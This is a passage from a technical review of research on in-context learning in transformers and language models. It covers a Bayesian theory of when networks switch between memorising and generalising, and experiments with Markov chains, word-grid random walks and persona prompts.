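In each setting, a network trains on sequences from K fixed tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues compare it with the memorising and generalising predictors defined earlier. The memorising predictor's prior covers the K training tasks, and the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution of tasks.

The setting closest to Markov chains is Balls and Urns. An urn holds balls of C types in fixed proportions, drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, and a training sequence consists of L independent draws from one of the K urns. An urn is in effect a Markov chain whose rows are all the same, so the order of the draws carries no information. If type i has come up nᵢ times in n draws, the two predictions for type j are

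memorising: P(next = j) = Σₖ wₖ × uₖ(j), with wₖ proportional to Πᵢ uₖ(i)^nᵢ

generalising: P(next = j) = (nⱼ + 1) / (n + C)

where uₖ(i) is the share of type i in urn k.

The second setting is linear regression, with the same two ideal predictors as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. In the third, classification, the network receives noisy labelled items and must label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the context and compares the copy with all K stored items, while the generalising predictor compares it with the items in the context.

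None of the experiments used chains in which the next state depends on the current one, so the evidence about the Markov chain task is indirect.

### Deriving the odds

The theory treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. With M for memorising and G for generalising, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | data) / P(G | data) = [ P(data | M) / P(data | G) ] × [ P(M) / P(G) ]

The first ratio on the right measures fit. If M's average loss on the training data is *a* nats lower than G's, each effective observation adds *a* nats to the log odds of M. A perfect Bayesian learner would make full use of each observation, but a network gains less from each further training step. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss the network can still remove shrinks as 1/N^α after N steps. Summing this over training gives an effective number of observations proportional to N^(1−α).

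The second ratio expresses a preference for simple solutions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor is the length in bits, S, of the shortest program that carries it out. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor a prior proportional to 2 to the power −S^β. The log odds are then

η = γ × N^(1−α) × a(K) − ln 2 × ( S_M(K)^β − S_G^β )

The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^−η) on the memorising one.

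The three constants come from a fit to the network's outputs:

- α sets how quickly extra training loses value. At α = 0 every step counts equally, while at α = 0.5 four times as many steps provide only twice the evidence.
- β sets how strongly program length counts against a predictor.
- γ sets the scale of the evidence, and absorbs details such as the batch size.

The derivation doesn't justify using one common γ for both predictors, which the formula requires. It obtains the effective number of observations by dividing by a predictor's own average loss. If M and G each used their own number, the losses would cancel and the fit term would vanish. Support for the formula therefore has to come mainly from how well it fits the data.

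### An example with 64 and 256 urns

This example uses eight types of ball and training sequences of 128 draws. Between ideal predictors, the memorising one has an advantage a of about 0.04 nats per draw with 64 urns and 0.03 with 256 (new calculations). If each program takes 4,000 bits and each stored urn adds 250 bits, the memorising predictor takes 20,000 bits for 64 urns and 68,000 for 256. The constants α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5 are invented for the example.

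For 64 urns, the complexity term is 0.69 × (20,000^0.25 − 4,000^0.25), or 2.7. After 10,000 steps, the fit term is 0.5 × 100 × 0.04, or 2.0.

| Urns K | Steps N | Fit term | Complexity term | Log odds η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 40,000 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 40,000 | 3.0 | 5.7 | −2.7 | 0.06 |

The generalising predictor leads at first. Four times as much training doubles the fit term and puts the memorising predictor ahead. With 256 urns, the generalising predictor leads again, because memorising now requires a longer program and improves accuracy less.

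The lead changes when η = 0, which happens after

N* = [ ln 2 × ( S_M^β − S_G^β ) / ( γ × a ) ]^( 1/(1−α) )

steps. In the example, N* is about 19,000 for 64 urns and 143,000 for 256, so four times as many urns need nearly eight times as much training.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained eleven networks, with K between 4 and 4,096, for each combination of task size, sequence length and MLP width. Training lasted 100,000 steps in the main experiments. They fitted the three constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of N and K and kept the rest for testing. The results cover 72 maps over N and K.

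| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of the predicted weight with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

Relative distance, described earlier, measures where a network's predictions lie between the two predictors. The predicted weight describes the same position, so the last column adds little once the formula fits the predictions themselves. The formula's small number of constants is more impressive. Park and colleagues' linear interpolation needs a separate fit for every saved network, which would mean more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps.

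Wurgaft and colleagues also removed the constants one at a time. Without α, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much earlier than they did, and without β it penalised complexity far too sharply. These tests show that the constants are necessary, but they don't compare the formula with other three-constant formulas that also produce a smooth boundary across the map.

The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, where the two predictors differ least in accuracy. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest extending it to new tasks next. The fit also leaves out the start of training, when no mixture of the two predictors yet describes the network well.

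### Predictions beyond the fit

Wurgaft and colleagues tested three further predictions, mainly on Balls and Urns with eight types and 128 draws.

They first checked whether plotting networks' approach to memorisation against N^(1−α) gives an S-shaped curve. It did, but with a constant learning rate many curves levelled off before full memorisation, which the theory doesn't predict. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the theory, but in regression this improvement largely disappeared when the learning-rate warmup lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

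The theory also predicts that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this using S-shaped curves they fitted to the data. This test is weak because any such curve changes fastest in the middle.

The most informative prediction is that the time to transience, N*, grows superlinearly with K. To observe the switch at high diversity, the experiments ran for 2 million training steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The measured times did grow superlinearly, but the last two departed from the theoretical curve because these networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than predicted.

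### Does the theory cover context length?

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the training length L, using 128, 256 and 320 draws for urns, 16, 32 and 64 examples for regression, and 128, 256 and 384 items for classification. The formula fitted well at each length, but its constants were fitted separately each time, so they haven't shown that results at one length predict results at another.

With 64 urns, increasing L from 128 to 320 reduces the memorising predictor's advantage from about 0.04 nats per draw to about 0.025, because the generalising predictor has more draws to learn from. If the constants stay the same, this would delay the switch in the worked example by a factor of about two and a half. However, longer sequences also put more data into each step, which could change γ.

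In the formula, the weight on memorising depends only on N and K, not on the context length n. It's therefore the same after 20 draws as after 200, and the same for familiar and unfamiliar sequences. The two predictors' own outputs change with n, but the theory can't describe a network that relies on one strategy in short contexts and another in long ones. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest studying such changes in future work.

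### Measuring complexity

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it. They write each predictor as a Python program, add any stored numbers it needs, compress everything together with four standard programs, and take the smallest compressed size. They leave out the software library that both predictors use, so an operation from that library adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if it is hard for a transformer to learn.

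This made the theory fail visibly in classification with items of 16 numbers. When K was small, the networks memorised, although the two programs had about the same compressed size and nearly the same accuracy. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalising program's size by five in those three conditions, which improved the fit, but the theory still gave memorising too little weight at some low values of K. The only independent justification for the correction is the plausible idea that copying from the context is harder for a transformer than its short program suggests.

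Turnbull and Simon provide a more serious counterexample from regression. The missing statistical patterns that delayed memorisation in their transformers were the task set's fourth-order statistics, which describe how often extreme values occur. With 256 tasks, networks memorised later when these statistics were 30 per cent of their usual size, and generalised throughout the run when they were zero. The number of stored values was the same in both cases, so program length is unlikely to explain the difference. A simpler network with fixed features generalised from only four carefully chosen tasks and had not memorised them after a billion training samples. If program length were the right measure of complexity, four tasks should be very easy to memorise.

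### Complexity can depend on depth

The difficulty of a method may also depend on how many layers a network has. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies this for linear regression in transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that pools information from the whole context. The paper limits how many numbers attention can pass on in total, then compares passing them all on in one layer with spreading them over several. A deep network can use what one layer extracts to determine what the next layer extracts, while a one-layer network has to extract everything according to rules set in advance.

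Whether this helps depends on the prior over the hidden rules. Under a Gaussian prior, a measurement reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result, so adapting to the results has no benefit. Raj and Reddy show that one layer is then as good as many.

They also construct a prior that is an eight-level binary tree with a rule at each of its 256 endpoints. A deep network can measure the first fork, identify which branch the context supports, and then measure only the next fork on that branch. They calculate that noise stops this method after about 5.6 levels, and stops a simple one-layer method, which measures combinations of all the forks at each level, after about 2.8.

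The trained networks largely behaved as predicted. Deep and one-layer networks had about the same loss under the Gaussian prior. On the tree, deep networks did better and even beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy found numerically, but they were less accurate than the adaptive strategy.

Raj and Reddy tested whether the deep networks were adapting by taking the attention keys, which determine what each layer extracts, from a sequence generated by one rule and inserting them while the network read a sequence generated by another. The error rose sharply when the two rules separated near the root of the tree and the swap began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the rules were close together in the tree or the swap began in a late layer.

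The same prediction problem can therefore be harder for a shallow network than for a deep one, although the shortest program that solves it is the same. The tree prior is a finite list of rules, like the memorising predictor's prior, so extra layers might help retrieval more than inference. This is a guess for Markov chains, because Raj and Reddy tested only regression and randomly drawn chains don't form a tree.

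### Explaining the race or describing it

Wurgaft and colleagues say they deliberately left out of their theory how training produces the trade-off between fit and complexity. This limits what the theory can explain about the competition between circuits.

The formula gives a single weight for each N and K, so it can't explain why, near 94 chains, some of Gibson and colleagues' networks formed an induction head and others didn't. It also couldn't have predicted that the threshold would roughly double when the researchers slowed the learning of one attention layer, because this change didn't affect the program length of any strategy. Matching the new threshold would require refitting the theory's constants afterwards.

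MLP width raises the same difficulty. In wider networks, memorisation covered more of the map, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret this as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks. This interpretation summarises the result, but the theory doesn't derive β from the width.

The account based on accuracy and complexity also leaves out the storage limit. For ten-state chains with L = 256, the average advantage of ideal bigram retrieval over bigram inference falls only from about 0.19 nats at K = 64 to about 0.17 at K = 7,000 (a new calculation). Any such advantage makes N* finite, so enough training should always bring retrieval back. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the required training time to become infinite only when the two predictors make nearly the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues estimate an upper threshold near K = 7,000, far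 below that point.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, try to replace the fitted constants with a calculation. They study the same urn task and count how many numbers each predictor has to learn. K urns with C types have K × (C − 1) free numbers, and a learner that makes the best use of T training draws has an average excess loss of about

K × (C − 1) / (2T)

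Memorising K urns with C types requires many more draws than K × C. The generalising rule is a fixed map from C counts to C probabilities, so learning it means estimating at most C² numbers, however many urns there are. A model should learn this rule first when K is much larger than C / (2g), where g is the rule's average gain in nats over a uniform guess. For eight types and 128 draws, g is about 0.29, so the threshold is around 14 urns. The losses of one-layer transformers followed both scales across a range of K and C, with no fitted constants.

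This explains the order of the two predictors when training data is scarce, but not the delays that Wurgaft and colleagues measured. Their urn networks received 64 new sequences of 128 draws at every step, or 8,192 draws in total, while 512 urns with eight types have only 3,584 free parameters. A few dozen steps therefore provide ample data to learn every urn, yet Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 10 million steps to observe the switch. Most of the delay must come from how the network learns, which Cagnetta and Christensen leave as an open problem.

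### From two strategies to four

Wurgaft and colleagues expect the theory to extend easily to Markov chains if it also models whether a predictor uses unigram or bigram statistics. The extended theory would weight each of the four strategies according to its fit and complexity. Because bigram retrieval is the most accurate on training chains, the other three could win only by being simpler.

Unigram inference could win early because its program is short and stores no chains. The unigram retrieval program, however, stores the same transition matrices as the bigram retrieval program and calculates the long-run shares from them in a few lines of code, so the two have nearly the same compressed size. With almost no advantage in simplicity, unigram retrieval should never have its own phase, but Park and colleagues found one in networks trained on few chains.

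That phase disappeared when the network was given a separate token for every transition, although such tokens hardly change the length of a program for either kind of retrieval. To explain both results, the complexity term would have to measure how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn from a given input.

With fixed constants, the formula also mispredicts how sequence length affects the switch from unigram to bigram inference. Longer training sequences increase bigram inference's average advantage, so the formula predicts an earlier switch, but in Gibson and colleagues' experiments with plain gradient descent, longer sequences delayed it. Refitting γ at each length could make the formula match these results, but it wouldn't explain the delay.

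Gibson and colleagues also calculated that, at K = 128, whether unigram retrieval or bigram inference has the lower ideal loss depends on sequence length. A theory covering all four strategies would therefore need to recalculate the fit terms for each sequence length L before comparing complexities.

The two-predictor version is better suited to the later part of training with 64 or more chains, when the two main competing predictors, bigram inference and bigram retrieval, use the same statistics. One could test it directly by fitting the three constants to runs with 64 to 256 chains, then predicting when retrieval returns in runs with 512 and 1,024 chains.

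## Language models given Markov chains in the prompt

Large language models train on ordinary text, so a randomly drawn Markov chain in the prompt was almost certainly not in their training data. Their predictions can therefore be compared only with the small networks' predictions on chains those networks were not trained on.

### Ten digits in Llama-3.1

Park and colleagues put chains from their usual distribution in the prompts of three Llama-3.1 language models from Meta, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They wrote the ten states as the digits 0 to 9, separated by commas so that the models would not treat neighbouring digits as one number. They counted only digits as possible predictions.

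The experiments used three prompts. One gave no hint about the process, another said that it was Markovian, and the most detailed one added that the next state depends only on the previous one. With no hint, the models' error was between that of unigram inference and that of bigram inference, and larger models did better. Describing the process made the 70-billion-parameter model much more accurate.

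A model's error can fall between those of two strategies even if the model doesn't mix them. For example, an ideal bigram predictor that used only the latest 100 of 400 states would never predict from state frequencies, but its error would be 0.25 nats, between the 0.10 of full bigram inference and the 0.49 of unigram inference. Fitting strategy weights to language models, as Park and colleagues did for their small networks, would help to show whether the models mix strategies, but they left this for future work.

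The commas may also make the test harder than the same chain without separators. When the model predicts a digit, the latest token is a comma, and the current state is the token before it. An attention head that matched only the latest token would attend to every earlier comma and average over all the digits that followed, which is unigram inference. To count transitions, the model has to match the digit and the comma together.

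The digit test can't measure whether a larger model retrieves more, because it includes no chains that the model is known to have stored. The effect of size therefore doesn't refute the finding that wider networks tend to use retrieval, although it seems to conflict with it.

### Random walks on a grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied a Markov chain with a simpler structure. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk moved from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the model had to continue the walk. Each word therefore had only two to four possible next words.

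Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. They also averaged the model's internal vectors for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted these averages along their principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most.

After 1,400 words, the plot resembled the grid, with neighbouring words close together. To measure this change, Park, Lee and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

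E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ × |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict.

Accuracy rose slowly with the logarithm of context length at first, then much faster. The context length at which the rise sped up grew as a power of the graph's size. Park, Lee and colleagues compare this with percolation, in which adding links to a network at random suddenly joins its fragments into one large piece. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are small. It also fits a random walk poorly, because the links a single walk has used always form one connected piece.

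### Could the model simply be counting transitions?

Park, Lee and colleagues considered whether the model might just copy earlier transitions. They assumed that a copier would be right whenever the current word had appeared before. If each word in the context is a random draw from C words, the probability of this after n words is

1 − ((C − 1)/C)ⁿ

This curve and a version that requires two earlier appearances both rise much earlier than Llama's accuracy did, so the researchers rejected copying as an explanation.

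But bigram inference doesn't become certain after a word pair appears only once. The table uses new calculations to compare their copier with the add-one formula for bigram inference on the 16-word grid.

| Words of context | Copying after one sighting | Bigram inference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Bigram inference also improves slowly at first and then faster when context length is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Its real observations outweigh its pseudo-counts after about C visits to the current word, or C² words of context, so the context length it needs also grows as a power of the graph's size. A late rise and a power law are therefore consistent with counting, though they don't show that Llama uses the add-one formula. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which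 reuses the grid task, treats its copying curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as limits on what a model can learn.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested this explanation by switching off attention heads. Arditi reproduced the grid result in the same Llama model, with an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. He then ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token, and separately by how strongly they attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

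| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

On this grid, unigram inference, which uses only how often each word occurs, would score about 0.21 (a new calculation), close to the last result. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy also stopped improving with more context. Gibson and colleagues found the same two-part circuit in small networks that use bigram inference.

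### Is the internal map used?

Arditi argues that the grid in the plots is a by-product of this circuit. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. He gave 16 words random vectors, then added the average of each word's neighbours' vectors to its own. This single step was enough to produce the grid.

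Switching off the top 32 induction heads left the grid in Llama intact, while switching off the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted it. Arditi acknowledges that his toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears so late when previous-token heads are active from the start.

Park, Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses the map. They changed the current word's vector so that its first two principal components matched those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68 per cent. However, the same components also help to tell the words apart, so the change may simply have made an induction head look up the wrong word.

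*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use the map for anything else. It found similar maps in Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The models predicted valid next words when the walk was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, although the maps were just as good. This may be because formatting tokens separate the message from the reply, so the latest token is no longer a word on the graph and an induction head has nothing useful to match.

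In another task, the models read a walk and then a few examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the maps.

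### Two graphs in one context

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that Llama both counts transitions and infers the graph. They alternated 100-token stretches from a grid and from a ring of 16 words. When both used the same words in equal proportions, the model's vectors contained both layouts, along separate directions.

The model also needed less context to learn the ring than the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple structures, because the ring's 16 links take 64 bits to describe and the grid's 24 links take 96. They expected plain counting to show no difference between the graphs. But a random walk returns to where it was two steps earlier half the time on the ring and a third of the time on the grid, so a model that copies from recent context would also get useful repetitions sooner on the ring. With only two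 graphs, the fit can't separate the effect of complexity from that of any other difference between them.

They then replaced the model's internal vector at the end of a ring prompt with the vector from a grid prompt ending in the same word. In layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99 per cent of the preference for the grid's neighbours. A swap this late replaces nearly everything that determines the prediction, so it would work however the model had reached its answer. After the swap, the model even favoured grid neighbours whose links had never appeared in the ring prompt, but those links could have come from the grid prompt.

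Their best evidence comes from a single direction calculated from many other prompts. Adding it to ring prompts recovered 45 per cent of the difference between the two graphs, while random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to represent some general information about which graph is in the prompt, although this direction was of little use for predicting individual links missing from the context.

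### When familiar words conflict with the graph

Weekdays provide something closer to the contest between retrieval and inference, because the model already knows their order. Park, Lee and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and showed the model random pairs of neighbours. (Only the step within each pair follows the ring, so the whole sequence isn't a walk.)

At first, the model predicted days in their usual order. This tendency fell quickly, then more slowly as the model began to follow the new ring. With enough context, its predictions followed the new order, but the usual order remained more prominent in its internal vectors. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the next two showed the new ring.

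Llama started from remembered transitions but could still use the ones in the context. In contrast, when the small network that had returned to bigram retrieval was given the repeating states 0, 1, 2, it followed a similar stored chain instead of the pattern in the context.

### Predicting when behaviour changes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to predict how many examples such a change takes. They asked language models whether they would make various statements. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The models answered in their usual way until the prompt contained enough examples for them to adopt the persona.

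The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. Their formula for the log odds of answering as the persona is

a × s + b + γ × n^(1−α)

Here s is the strength of the steering, n is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constant a sets the effect of steering, γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. Wurgaft and colleagues applied the same power to the number of training steps, but here it describes a change within one prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

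The persona takes over when the log odds reach zero, after

n* = [ −(a × s + b) / γ ]^( 1/(1−α) )

examples. Suppose that b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the change comes after (6/2)², or 9, examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings it forward to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 delays it to 16.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the predicted and measured values of n* had a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit, but they didn't test it on prompts longer than those in the fit. The result therefore shows that the formula can predict how steering changes n*, but it doesn't show that a formula fitted to short prompts can predict what happens in long ones.

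The persona experiments also can't distinguish between a single Bayesian predictor, weights that depend only on context length, and separate circuits. Every example supported the persona, so the evidence for it grew with the length of the context. Comparing prompts of equal length with different proportions of persona answers would separate the effect of evidence from that of length.

### What carries over from the small networks

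Nobody can calculate retrieval for a language model as they can for the small networks. The formula requires every stored transition matrix and its probability in training, which are not known for ordinary text. The proximity test cannot be used for the same reason. K also has no clear meaning for a language model, so the thresholds near 94 and 7,000 chains cannot be used to predict what Llama will do.

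Both inference strategies need only the context, so their predictions also apply to language models. Researchers can run the shuffling test on a sequence of digits, or fit a language model's predictions as a mixture of unigram and bigram inference at each context length. Arditi's experiment already supports the prediction that disabling either half of the induction circuit damages bigram inference.

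The weekday and persona results also agree with a weaker form of the prediction about retrieval. When a model has a known tendency, such as giving the weekdays in order, conflicting evidence should outweigh it only after enough context, and a stronger tendency should take more context to overcome. The results don't imply that the model will switch at the same context length as a small network, or that it will use unigram inference before it switches.

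Transience is possible here but untested. Researchers could test for it by giving new chains to checkpoints saved throughout a language model's training and checking whether the error falls and later rises. A rise would show that the model had become worse at using unfamiliar transitions, but without a list of stored chains, researchers couldn't tell whether retrieval was the cause.
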